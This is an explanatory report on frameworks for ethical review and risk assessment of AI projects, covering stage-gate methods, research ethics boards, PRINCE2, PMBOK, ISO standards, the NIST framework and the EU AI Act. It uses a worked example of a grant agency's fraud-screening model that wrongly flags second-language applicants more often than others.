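# Process frameworks for ethical review and risk assessment of AI development projects

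## Project methods and the idea of an ethical review

An ethical review of an AI project systematically examines whether and how the project should go ahead, given its effects on people. Many organisations that build or buy AI systems run such reviews with tools from project management. They divide the project into stages with a decision at the end of each, keep a running list of risks, and consult the people who have a stake in the result. Companies developed these tools largely to avoid spending money on projects that would fail. In an ethical review, reviewers have to use them to find out whom the project might hurt and decide whether that is acceptable.

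### Stages and gates

Robert Cooper, a management scholar at McMaster University in Canada, developed the best-known system of staged decisions. *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented it as a new tool for managing new products, two years after the name first appeared in print. Cooper traces the first generation of phased reviews to NASA in the 1960s, and in the same article he criticizes the second generation as slow and bureaucratic.

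A stage is a block of project work that ends in a decision on whether to continue. A gate is the decision point between two stages, with required evidence, set criteria and a recorded outcome. The gatekeeper is the person or panel with authority to make that decision. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes the current version, which has five stages: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. A gate comes before each stage. The gatekeepers are senior managers from different departments who control the money and staff the next stage needs.

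Every gate has deliverables, criteria and an output. The deliverables are what the team must bring, such as research findings, test results and an updated plan, and the team knows the list in advance. The criteria are the standards against which the gatekeepers judge the project. In an example from KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a short British guide to the method, the deliverable might be a forecast of market growth, and the criterion that the forecast be 6% or better. A team can therefore submit every deliverable and still fail. Stage-Gate, the firm that markets the method, uses six criteria, all of which concern the project's value to the company or its chance of success: strategic fit, product and competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's core competencies, and financial reward against risk.

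Each gate produces one of four decisions, together with a plan. "Go" releases money and people for the next stage and sets the date of the next gate. "Kill" ends the project. "Hold" suspends it, usually because the case is promising but too weak to proceed now. "Recycle" requires the team to repeat the previous stage and gather more information, as Mind Tools explains. Between gates, the gatekeepers generally step in only for exceptions.

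Companies adopted the method widely. Cooper cites one benchmarking study in which 88% of American firms that develop new products used it, and a later worldwide survey in which about 54% used it or something similar. He also credits it with higher success rates and shorter development times, but he owns the trademark in Canada and Europe, so these claims need some discounting. Thamhain (2000) has less of a stake in the method. For *Accelerating product developments via phase-gate processes*, he gathered questionnaires, interviews and observations from 294 professionals on 62 project teams between 1993 and 1998. He concluded that gates work when managers install and run them well, but reported that many managers had mixed results: more administration, stifled decisions, and accountability that moved away from the project team. This shift in accountability matters a good deal for ethics, because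 a team that leaves ethical questions to the panel at the next gate may stop asking them itself.

### The register and the stakeholder list

A risk register is the running record of a project's risks, with the cause, score, owner, treatment and status of each. As an invented example, the following entry comes from the register of a public agency that is developing a model to choose which grant applications its staff check by hand for fraud.

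| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model misses its launch date |
| Cause | Records of past fraud cases exist only on paper |
| Likelihood | 4 out of 5 |
| Impact | 3 out of 5 |
| Score | 12 (likelihood times impact) |
| Owner | Data manager |
| Treatment | Hire two clerks to type in the records before development starts |
| Status | Open; the team looks at it again at the next gate |

The owner is responsible for the treatment, and the project manager uses the score to see which entries need attention soonest. "Impact" here means impact on the project, so a late launch scores 3 for its effect on the schedule and the budget.

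A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the project or be affected by it, including people who never use the system, but in ordinary projects stakeholder analysis had a fairly narrow purpose. The team listed the people and groups with an interest in the work, estimated how much influence each had and whether they favoured it, and then planned whom to consult, whom to keep informed and whom to win over. A head of department who could withdraw staff therefore got a lot of attention. Thamhain's advice focuses mainly on people within the organisation. He wants "the stakeholders of the business process" to set the gate criteria together, and ideally the reviewers would be the people who will receive the work from the stage under review. The outsiders he includes are contractors and suppliers. Cooper's model goes further and involves customers at every stage. But customers can usually refuse to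 buy, which gives the company a reason to listen to them, while a person who needs a grant from the only agency that offers it has no such leverage.

### When the risk falls on someone else

Unlike a project risk, which threatens the project's objectives, an ethical risk falls on other people, who may not be present when the team fills in the risk register. The full harm can occur even when the project meets all its objectives.

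The grant agency's draft model is an example of this. The agency receives 40,000 applications a year, of which 800 (2%) are fraudulent, and staff have time to check 4,000. The 4,000 applications that the model picks include 480 of the fraudulent ones, while a random 4,000 would include about 80 on average. The agency's own objective is to catch fraud with a fixed number of staff, and by that measure the model is six times as good as random selection.

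The other 3,520 applicants the model selects are honest, and manual checks by staff delay their payments. They make up 9.0% of all 39,200 honest applicants. This share is the model's wrong-flag rate, and it differs sharply between people who apply in a second language and everyone else.

| Honest applicants | Number | Model's picks | Wrong-flag rate | Expected picks in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
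| Applying in a second language | 7,840 | 1,176 | 15.0% | 784 |
| All others | 31,360 | 2,344 | 7.5% | 3,136 |
| Total | 39,200 | 3,520 | 9.0% | 3,920 |

The model delays 400 fewer honest people than a random draw of the same size would, but the entire reduction is among people who apply in their first language. Among second-language applicants, it delays 392 more honest people than the random draw would. Someone has to decide whether catching 400 more frauds justifies those extra delays, and nothing in the agency's schedule, budget or fraud target requires anyone to raise the question.

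Each of the tools needs some adjustment before it will detect a problem like this one. In the register, a manager who thinks only of the project might enter the risk as "newspapers report that the model is unfair", with a press statement as the treatment. The statement could well lower the agency's risk, but 1,176 people would wait as long as before. An entry for the ethical risk has to name the people who bear the harm and measure the impact on them, because a delay may cost an applicant the month's rent even if it costs the agency nothing. Accepting an ethical risk also differs from accepting a project risk, where the organisation mostly risks its own money. With an ethical risk, it is deciding on behalf of people who have not agreed to the risk and may get nothing in return.

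Ranking stakeholders by influence would put second-language applicants near the bottom, though they have the most to lose, so an ethical review has to consider people's exposure to harm as well as their power. Gates need criteria about effects on people alongside the commercial ones. SPICE, a British geoengineering project, used a gate with criteria for responsible innovation around 2011. Gatekeepers must also be willing to choose "kill" or "recycle" for a project that is doing well by every other measure, which is difficult for managers whose own targets depend on the launch.

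### Why research ethics boards seldom see these projects

Universities and hospitals already have committees that judge whether work might harm people. In the United States these are institutional review boards, and the Common Rule, a federal regulation, requires their approval for research on human subjects. Most AI projects never go to these boards, though they would be a natural place for review. A board that did receive one could consider only part of the harm.

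The first obstacle is that the US federal rule on human subjects research does not cover much AI development. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that builds a product with its own money is normally outside it. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and much AI development has no such aim. A human subject is a living individual from whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. Developers often do neither, because they work with existing records stripped of names. Research on such non-identifiable data was still outside the rule in April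 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

Boards have also read the definition narrowly. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that boards at Stanford and similar universities do not treat a study as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, disagreed with that reading in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It argued that the regulation was never intended to make boards ask whether identifiable data is really "about" a person. But it also found that an exemption for the reuse of existing data covers much AI research anyway, so such work can comply with the rule without adequately protecting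 anyone.

The effect shows up in the checklists that some AI conferences attach to papers. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), a paper on fairness in automated classification, has "NA" beside the question about board approval, with the explanation that the research involves no human subjects. This answer is correct under the rule, even though the paper is about the unfair treatment of people. One paper doesn't show how common the answer is.

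When a project does reach a board, the board must find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A federal guidebook for boards, hosted by LSU, gives two examples of such effects: findings about memory might help advertisers encourage harmful habits, and findings about race or gender and intelligence might change public policy. SACHRP expected most boards to read the clause as excluding harms to groups from profiling or from the reinforcement of existing bias. It also found it odd that a board may count benefits to society at large in a study's favour but may not count harms to society at large against it.

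The grant agency's model would probably escape review at several of these points. If the agency has no federal backing, the rule does not apply. If it does, the agency can argue that it is building a tool for its own use and not producing general knowledge. SACHRP would dispute that argument because it considers a tool for data not yet collected to be as much a product of research as a new diagnostic test. But even a board that agreed with SACHRP would look mainly at the past applicants whose records trained the model, and at the privacy of those records, because the 1,176 people who will wait for their money next year are not research subjects.

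Some of the people closest to the boards want them to consider a wider range of harms. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommended that boards identify and reduce more-than-minimal risks to people whom researchers never recruited or asked for consent, as many boards already do. The committee took seriously the complaint that boards already overreach, and it wanted the new duty limited in scope. It looked to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, rather than boards, to address harm to groups from research on non-identifiable data. In August 2025, the University of Washington widened its definition of a human subject, so some medical AI research on de-identified records now needs board approval. Its reviewers do examine bias, but the stated reason for the change was the risk that someone might re-identify the subjects. Federal policy is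 unsettled. The Congressional Research Service lists the federal human-subjects rule's fitness for AI development among the questions policymakers may consider, and *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article, reports plans to loosen the rule.

Bernstein and colleagues instead built a separate body, the Ethics and Society Review, to examine risks to society. A large AI institute at Stanford withholds grant money until researchers complete the review. Across 41 proposals in its first year, the panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible harmful second uses, and gaps in who appears in the data. The long-range clause keeps ordinary boards from considering similar concerns. An organisation outside a university has no such institute to withhold money, so if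 it wants its AI projects reviewed, it has to set up the review itself, usually with project tools its managers already know.

### What the tools take for granted

Those tools carry assumptions from product development, one of which is that the project has a defined end. Stage-Gate describes innovation as a process that "ends once a product or service is successfully launched". Cooper extends the process slightly, to a formal review after launch, when responsibility passes to routine management.

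Another assumption is that the product is fixed by launch. Cooper insists that real projects return to earlier steps and that a team may change the product's definition during development. But the product that goes on sale is supposed to be the same one that passed its tests and that the gatekeepers approved.

The tools also rest on the assumption that uncertainty shrinks as work proceeds. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which both the bets and the players' information about the cards grow with each round. A company can sensibly spend more at each stage because it knows more than it did at the last gate. An AI system that keeps learning or changing after approval can make all three assumptions false.

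## Choosing a framework and fitting it to an AI project

Few organisations need to invent a process for ethical review. They can add ethical checks to the project method they already use, adopt a process that ethicists wrote for AI, or follow a risk-management standard. A project method mostly produces plans and decisions about whether to continue. An ethics process produces written reasons for design choices, and a risk standard produces evidence that someone looked for hazards and dealt with them. Many organisations combine the three because each leaves gaps that another can fill.

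### Project methods with ethics added

The British government developed PRINCE2, a project management method that many public bodies use. It divides a project into stages, and a project board must authorise each one. The board has three roles: an executive who is accountable for the business case, a senior user who represents the people who will use the product, and a senior supplier who represents the people who build it. The board also sets tolerances, which are limits on how far the project may depart from its plan in areas such as time, cost and quality. If the project manager forecasts a breach, they tell the board immediately instead of waiting until the end of the stage.

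An agency could apply most of this to ethics without changing it. For example, the grant agency's board could set a tolerance for how often second-language applicants are wrongly flagged. PRINCE2 teams also write quality criteria for each product before they build it, and these can include a fairness test.

The board is harder to adapt. For the grant model, the senior user would probably be the manager of the staff who check applications, so nobody on the board would speak for the applicants. PRINCE2 also has a principle of continued business justification, under which the board should stop a project that is no longer worth its cost to the organisation. A model that saves the agency money but harms applicants would easily pass that test. The agency would have to give someone on the board, or someone who reports to it, the job of representing applicants.

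The other widely used general method is the PMBOK Guide, from the Project Management Institute, an American professional body. It contains principles and advice that managers adapt to each project, whereas PRINCE2 prescribes a sequence of steps. *Is PMBOK Guide the Right Fit for AI?* (Burdakov and Ahn, 2025) compares the guide's seventh edition with five features of AI projects: dependence on data, uncertainty and experimentation, iterative development, the need for specialised expertise, and ethical considerations.

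Their evidence includes 39 expert ratings from six AI projects. The experts scored each feature's importance from 1 to 10 and put particular weight on data, experimentation and expertise, but they did not score the PMBOK Guide. Burdakov and Ahn themselves judged that the guide fits AI projects poorly, based on the research literature and on case studies that include several software projects at Intel, where both of them work.

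They found gaps under all five features. The guide has little on managing data, including its ownership, quality and bias. It mentions iterative work but has nothing specific on retraining a model, feeding results back into development, or drift, the change over time in a system's data that alters its performance. It does not explain how to divide roles among specialists from different fields, and its ethical guidance is limited.

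Their point about uncertainty matters most for staged review. In an AI project, uncertainty can stay constant or even grow as experiments go on, so gatekeepers at the third gate may know little more than they did at the first.

For ethics, Burdakov and Ahn propose additions to six of the guide's eight "performance domains", the areas of activity that it treats as critical:

- **Stakeholders:** involve ethicists, regulators, advocacy groups and the public, and give affected communities a way to comment on outcomes.
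- **Team:** bring in expertise in AI ethics.
- **Project work:** build fairness, transparency and accountability into every phase.
- **Delivery:** track ethical compliance after release.
- **Measurement:** carry out ethical and social impact assessments, fairness audits and bias audits.
- **Uncertainty:** add risks such as biased data and drift, with a plan to reduce each.

The two domains without an ethics entry are "planning" and "development approach and life cycle". This omission is awkward because those are the domains in which a manager decides the timing of work and the conditions for starting the next phase. The paper's advice on data does include planning for legal and ethical constraints, such as licences and privacy law. But a manager could follow the whole ethics list, receive a bad fairness audit and still have no rule about who decides what happens next. The paper also doesn't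 report trying its additions on a real project.

The guide has since changed. The eighth edition of the Project Management Institute's *PMBOK® Guide* (2025) has six principles and seven domains, down from twelve and eight in the seventh, according to the University of Sydney's *Project management is changing*. It brings back guidance on processes in a non-prescriptive form. One of the seven domains is governance, which gives decisions about ethics a more obvious place. The others are scope, schedule, finance, stakeholders, resources and risk, so data still has no domain of its own.

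The new edition also has an appendix on AI. The blog post *PMBOK® 8 Has Arrived* lists its contents as adoption strategies, market maturity, common use cases, and ethics and responsible use. This list suggests that the appendix is more about using AI at work than building AI systems, so the gaps on data and retraining probably remain.

### Processes built around ethical values

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a process for turning ethical principles into project tasks, which it calls process-based governance. The framework grew out of guidance that the institute published with two UK government offices in 2019. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023) introduces the eight workbooks that now teach civil servants how to use it.

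The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) adapts the framework for the UK's Department for Business and Trade. The work runs in this order:

1. The team establishes whether the product is AI at all, writes a summary of the project, makes a first analysis of the risks and lists the people whom the system may affect. One of the questions for the summary is whether the system will keep learning in use or stay static.
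2. It decides which of six principles matter for this project: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. It breaks each one down into more specific "core attributes", and consults stakeholders about them.
3. It assesses data protection and, where necessary, copyright and patents.
4. It goes through twelve stages of the system's life, from planning to retirement, looks for ethical risks at each and gives named people the job of dealing with them.
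5. After release, it tests performance, revisits the impact assessment, and retrains or withdraws the model if the results are poor.

The main output is a process log, an index of the project's decisions and the evidence for them. It covers fourteen items, from the reasons for classing the product as AI to the plan for monitoring it. With a good log, an auditor can find out years later who decided what, and why.

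The framework is less helpful when someone has to refuse a project. The team rates each risk factor as moderate, major or prohibitive, and project leaders meet at each major phase to discuss ethical issues. But the organisation still has to decide who may stop a project, and an expert committee is only one of several forms of peer review the framework suggests.

Ethics by Design has a similar aim but is more directly a tool for engineers. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) starts from six fixed principles: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. It derives requirements from these principles, and then 63 numbered tasks across six phases of development.

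In the first phase, the team compares the system's objectives with the principles. If the two are fundamentally incompatible, the project should not proceed. The team then specifies its requirements, assesses the ethical risks and writes a plan that names who will do each ethical task. High-level design follows and has 21 tasks, such as making sure people will know when they are subject to the system's decisions. During data preparation, the team treats all data as biased or incomplete until it has shown otherwise. Detailed development has another 21 tasks, including a check for bias in the algorithm itself. In the last phase, testing, developers treat an ethical failure as seriously as a bug, and a working system is not finished until it meets its ethical requirements.

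Dainow and Brey wrote the document at the European Commission's request, for researchers who apply to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. It is neither official EU guidance nor mandatory. (The published version still has what look like a reviewer's comments in the middle of the section on privacy.)

Applicants must go through the Commission's own ethics appraisal, which the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes. They first complete a table of ethical issues, which has AI as one of its ten categories, and explain how they will handle each issue that applies. The Commission then screens the proposal with help from independent experts, and sends serious or complex cases to a fuller assessment before anyone signs the grant agreement. That assessment can clear the project, attach conditions to the grant or require more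 information. If the project fails a second assessment, the Commission cannot fund it.

The Commission can refuse to fund a project. Once the work has started, researchers must report any substantial new ethical issue, and the Commission can check or audit the project and, in severe cases, end the grant. The University of Ljubljana recommends Ethics by Design, which gives developers weekly tasks, as a way to stay compliant between these checks.

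The two ethics processes differ mainly in how much they specify in advance. Engineers with no training in ethics can start on Dainow and Brey's tasks straight away, but a team that relies on a ready-made list may miss a harm that isn't on it. To prevent this, Dainow and Brey recommend involving an ethicist and outside stakeholders at the start. The Turing framework leaves more for each team to work out with the people affected. This makes the team more likely to notice unexpected harms, but it takes longer, and the team could finish with a thoughtful log but no firm requirements for the system.

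### From a value to a record

In both processes, a team turns a broad value into something it can test and write down. The grant agency could do this for fairness as follows.

| Step | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Meaning in this project | Honest applicants should not face more delays because they apply in a second language |
| Requirement | On test data, the wrong-flag rate for second-language applicants is at most 1.25 times the rate for everyone else |
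| Task | The data manager compares how often staff checked each group in the past, and corrects the training data if the rates differ |
| Record | The past check rates, the correction, both wrong-flag rates before and after it, the date and the data manager's name |

When an agency trains a fraud-detection model on its own records, the data may reflect whom its staff chose to check. If they checked second-language applicants twice as often as other applicants, they would have caught a larger share of the fraud in that group, and the model could treat a second language as a sign of fraud. Dainow and Brey include a formal bias assessment for such problems, and they insist that developers both correct the data and document how they did it.

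The draft model fails the requirement because its rates are 15.0% for second-language applicants and 7.5% for everyone else, a ratio of 2. If the rate for everyone else stayed at 7.5%, the ceiling for second-language applicants would be about 9.4%. At most 735 honest second-language applicants a year would then wait for a manual check, compared with 1,176 under the draft model.

Neither framework supplies the figure of 1.25, so the agency has to choose it. A stricter figure might mean the model catches less fraud. The agency could also choose a different measure, such as the length of the delay. The written requirement at least lets an applicant or an auditor see what the agency chose and challenge it.

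### Risk-management standards and the AI Act

Most risk frameworks derive from ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. An organisation that follows it sets criteria for judging risk, identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with the criteria and treats those it will not accept. It consults people, monitors the results and keeps records throughout.

ISO 31000:2018 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Those objectives are usually the organisation's own, so for an ethical review the team has to add the interests of the people the project affects, or the process may miss harm to them.

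ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI work as a whole. It requires a management system with policies, clear responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation runs its AI work, not any particular system. A certified company could still release a model with the grant agency's wrong-flag rates if it had assessed the risk properly and recorded its reasons for accepting it.

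The same standard requires impact assessments but gives little detail on how to do them. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) provides that detail, including when to carry out an assessment, who should do it, who should approve it, and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses. The assessors document the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, its data, the setting in which it will operate, and its likely benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. This makes it a better starting point than ISO 31000 for a team whose main concern is harm to other people.

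The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities. In "Map", a team describes the system's setting and the people it could affect, in enough detail for a first decision on whether to go ahead. In "Measure", it tests for the risks, and in "Manage", it decides which to treat and whether development or release should proceed. NIST lets each organisation set its own acceptable level of risk, so two organisations could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

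Article 9 of the EU AI Act is different because it is law. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop such a system, or have someone develop it, and then sell it or put it into use under their own name. A provider must manage risk as a "continuous iterative process" through the system's whole life. The steps are close to those of ISO 31000, but they address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider normal use, foreseeable misuse and what it learns from monitoring the system after release.

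The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot remove, and gives the system's users the information and training they need. It must judge the remaining, or residual, risk to be acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it excludes some harms that come from how a customer uses the system. The provider also makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with Article 9, because the certificate concerns the organisation and the article concerns each system.

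| Document | What it produces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Risk criteria, assessments and treatment plans | Voluntary; not for certification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for all the organisation's AI work | Voluntary; certifiable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | An impact assessment for one system | Voluntary guidance; not for certification |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A description of the risks, test results and decisions on treatment | Voluntary; NIST offers no certification |
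| Article 9 of the EU AI Act | A documented risk-management system for each high-risk system | Binding on providers once the Act's high-risk rules apply |

In practice, "voluntary" can be misleading. A large customer can write ISO/IEC 42001 into a contract, and the supplier then has little choice.

### Fitting a framework to short cycles

Many AI teams have no single design phase in which they could work through 21 design tasks. They work in short cycles, often two weeks long, and any cycle may change the data, the model or even the goal. Burdakov and Ahn report that some experiments run across several cycles, while others change direction in the middle of one. They recommend fixed cycles for the ordinary software and a looser schedule for work on the model.

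The ethics frameworks don't require teams to complete stages in a fixed order, although their diagrams look linear. The Alan Turing Institute notes that teams often repeat stages or carry them out in parallel, and that choosing a model may change how a team needs to clean and label its data. Dainow and Brey expect each team to find the equivalents of their six phases in its own method and add each phase's tasks there.

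A practical way to do this is to sort the tasks by how often they need doing. The team compares the system's purpose with ethical principles at the start, and again if the purpose changes. It assesses the data for bias whenever it adds a source. It tests the model's behaviour with every new version, so these tests belong in the "definition of done", the agile term for the conditions that work must meet before the team counts it as finished. The remaining tasks go into the backlog, the team's ordered list of work, and each one needs an owner.

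For the grant agency, the definition of done would include the two wrong-flag rates. Suppose that in the fifth cycle a developer adds the time an applicant took to fill in the form as an input to the model. This helps to predict fraud, but people who write in a second language also take longer, so their wrong-flag rate rises. A test on every version would catch the rise within two weeks, but a review of the original design could not have caught it because the input did not exist then.

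PRINCE2 Agile, a version of PRINCE2 for teams that work in cycles, keeps time and cost fixed and lets the team drop less important features when it falls behind. If the fairness test is just another item in the backlog, the team may drop it too. The agency can prevent this by marking the test as essential, so that only the board can remove it.

Frequent testing also makes it easier to pass by luck. Suppose the agency tests each version on the same 500 honest second-language applicants, with a ceiling of 9.4% on wrong flags. A version with a true wrong-flag rate of 11% would pass about one time in nine. If the team tried eight such versions and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 60% of the time. Successive versions tend to resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but the team would still be likely to pick the luckiest version. The agency should therefore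 set aside applications that the developers never see, and use them only for formal decisions.

It makes more sense to tie those decisions to events that change how the project could affect people, such as the first use of real applicants' data or the first live decision. Making them every two weeks would take up all of the board's time. Between these events, the team keeps working and adds an entry to the log for each version, so the board can see which model it is approving and what changed since the last one.

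### Matching the framework to the organisation

EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to have a process that satisfies Article 9, whatever else they use. For other organisations, size matters a good deal. Dainow and Brey suggest that a senior developer could oversee ethics part-time in a small organisation, while a large one might have a department for it. They argue that in either case the people responsible need the authority to enforce their decisions. A senior developer may well have that authority, but will often be judging their own work or a colleague's.

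| Organisation | Where to start | What this misses | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | Its existing project method, with the relevant Ethics by Design tasks in the backlog | Independence, since the people who check the system also build it | An outsider who can delay the release |
| Public body | The Turing framework's process log, within the stages of PRINCE2 or a similar method | A clear power to refuse, and a voice for the public on the project board | A gatekeeper whose own targets do not depend on the launch, and a board member who represents the people affected |
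| Research funder | An ethics appraisal before the grant, and Ethics by Design during the project | Harm that appears after the grant ends | A named person or body responsible for later use |
| Regulated manufacturer | Article 9 for each high-risk system, and ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation | Whether the product is worth building at all, and some harms that depend on how customers use it | An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 before development begins |

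## Deciding which projects are reviewed, how closely and by whom

A large organisation may start dozens of AI projects in a year, from spelling checkers to systems that help decide who receives a benefit, and its reviewers cannot examine them all in depth. Triage means sorting projects by likely harm to decide how closely to review each one. It has to happen early, when the organisation knows least about the system.

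### Two kinds of mistake

Triage can let a harmful project through with little or no review, or it can send reviewers so many harmless projects that they have no time for the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold for full review makes the first mistake less common but the second more common.

Suppose a government department starts 100 AI projects a year, 10 of which could seriously harm people, and its review board has time for 20 full reviews. If the threshold for review is high, the board receives 12 projects, including six of the 10, and the other four go ahead unexamined. If the threshold is low, the board receives 50 projects, including nine of the 10, but it can spend only 40% of the time a full review needs on each. It may then approve some of the nine because nobody read the test results properly.

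An unnecessary review might delay a team by a few weeks, while a harmful project that escapes review may go unnoticed until it has hurt people. It therefore makes sense to give a brief second look to every project that seems at all doubtful, and to save full reviews for those that still look risky.

Missed projects are also harder to notice, because the board sees every harmless project that triage sends it but none of the harmful ones that triage lets through. It can estimate how many were missed by reviewing a random sample of the projects let through. If the department used the high threshold and then reviewed 10 of the 88 projects it had let through, it would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one of the four harmful ones. Over three similar years, the chance would rise to about 77%.

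### Sorting by listed use

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by their intended use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and some other systems, and few obligations apply to most of the rest.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain, with practical examples, the two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery. The second is to have an intended use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential public services.

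Annex III has exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a person's assessment. These exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or reliability.

The grant agency's model would probably be high-risk if the grants help people pay for essentials such as rent, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The agency might claim the exception for preparatory work, since staff check the applications and make the decisions. But the model estimates how likely each applicant is to commit fraud, which looks like profiling, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. If the grants paid for something less essential, such as garden sheds, the same model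 with the same wrong-flag rates might not be high-risk.

A list is quick to use, and a team can't lower its project's risk classification by making optimistic claims about its safeguards. However, the list may leave out a harmful use. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, describes the Act's closed list as a choice in favour of innovation. That choice accepts some side effects for individuals and society in return for future benefits. An organisation that wants to be more cautious can keep a longer list of its own.

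The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), they were postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which are mostly stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

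### The EU's impact assessment

For some organisations, high-risk status also brings a duty to carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of a system's likely effects on people and society. The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system. (Article 9, on risk management, applies to the providers. The grant agency would be both, because it builds the model and uses it.)

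The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A private manufacturer that uses a high-risk system to choose between job applicants would not have this duty.

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. Article 27 lists six items, and the grant agency's answers for its draft model might look like this.

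| Required content | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The model ranks applications, and staff check the top 4,000 by hand before payment |
| Period and frequency of use | On all 40,000 applications a year, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue |
| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially the 7,840 honest ones who apply in a second language |
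| Specific risks of harm to them | Late payment; a wrong-flag rate of 15.0% for second-language applicants and 7.5% for everyone else |
| Human oversight | Staff decide every application they check, and a supervisor can release urgent cases without a check |
| Measures if the harm occurs | A time limit on checks, a complaints procedure in several languages, and a named official who can suspend the model |

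The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority and must update the information if something changes. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one from the provider. It can also refer to its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law may already require for this kind of profiling.

Completing the six items commits the agency to little. Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable harm, and the agency would not have to consult applicants or wait for the authority's approval. It could submit the table above, which shows a wrong-flag rate twice as high for one group, and start using the model. The article also doesn't explain how to judge how serious a harm is. Mantelero calls the lack of agreed models for assessing risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act, and proposes the building blocks of such a model.

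The European Commission's AI Office has to produce a template questionnaire for these assessments. It was still developing one after the June 2026 vote on the amendments, according to Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's guide. Deployers who want to start early therefore need their own form.

### Whether teams can classify their own systems

Under the AI Act, the provider normally makes the first judgement about whether its system is high-risk. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested how well practitioners make this judgement. They built a web tool that turned the Act's rules into a series of questions, and asked 78 employees of one very large industrial company to use it on AI systems. Eleven used it while researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone after a short tutorial.

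In several cases, participants misunderstood the rules and misclassified their systems. On the question about banned practices, for example, several considered how someone might misuse the system rather than its intended use. Many had trouble with the definition of "AI system". "Safety component" was also difficult, partly because EU machinery law defines it differently. Participants found it hardest to classify systems that had many functions or were still in development, which is a problem because triage happens during development.

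Of the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether other EU product laws require a third-party assessment. Answering it requires knowledge of up to 20 laws. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only about 9% clicked on the expert's contact details. Participants opened definitions and worked examples far more often.

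Schnitzer and colleagues give no error rate for either group, so nobody can use the study to estimate how many systems teams misclassify. It does suggest that a team's own answer should be a first draft. Someone outside the team should check it without waiting to be asked, since most participants never asked. Worked examples will probably help more than links to the law, which the researchers found the least effective kind of support.

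### The American test

US federal agencies classify AI systems by how their output is used. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, set out the test in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. A system is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they document why a particular system is not.

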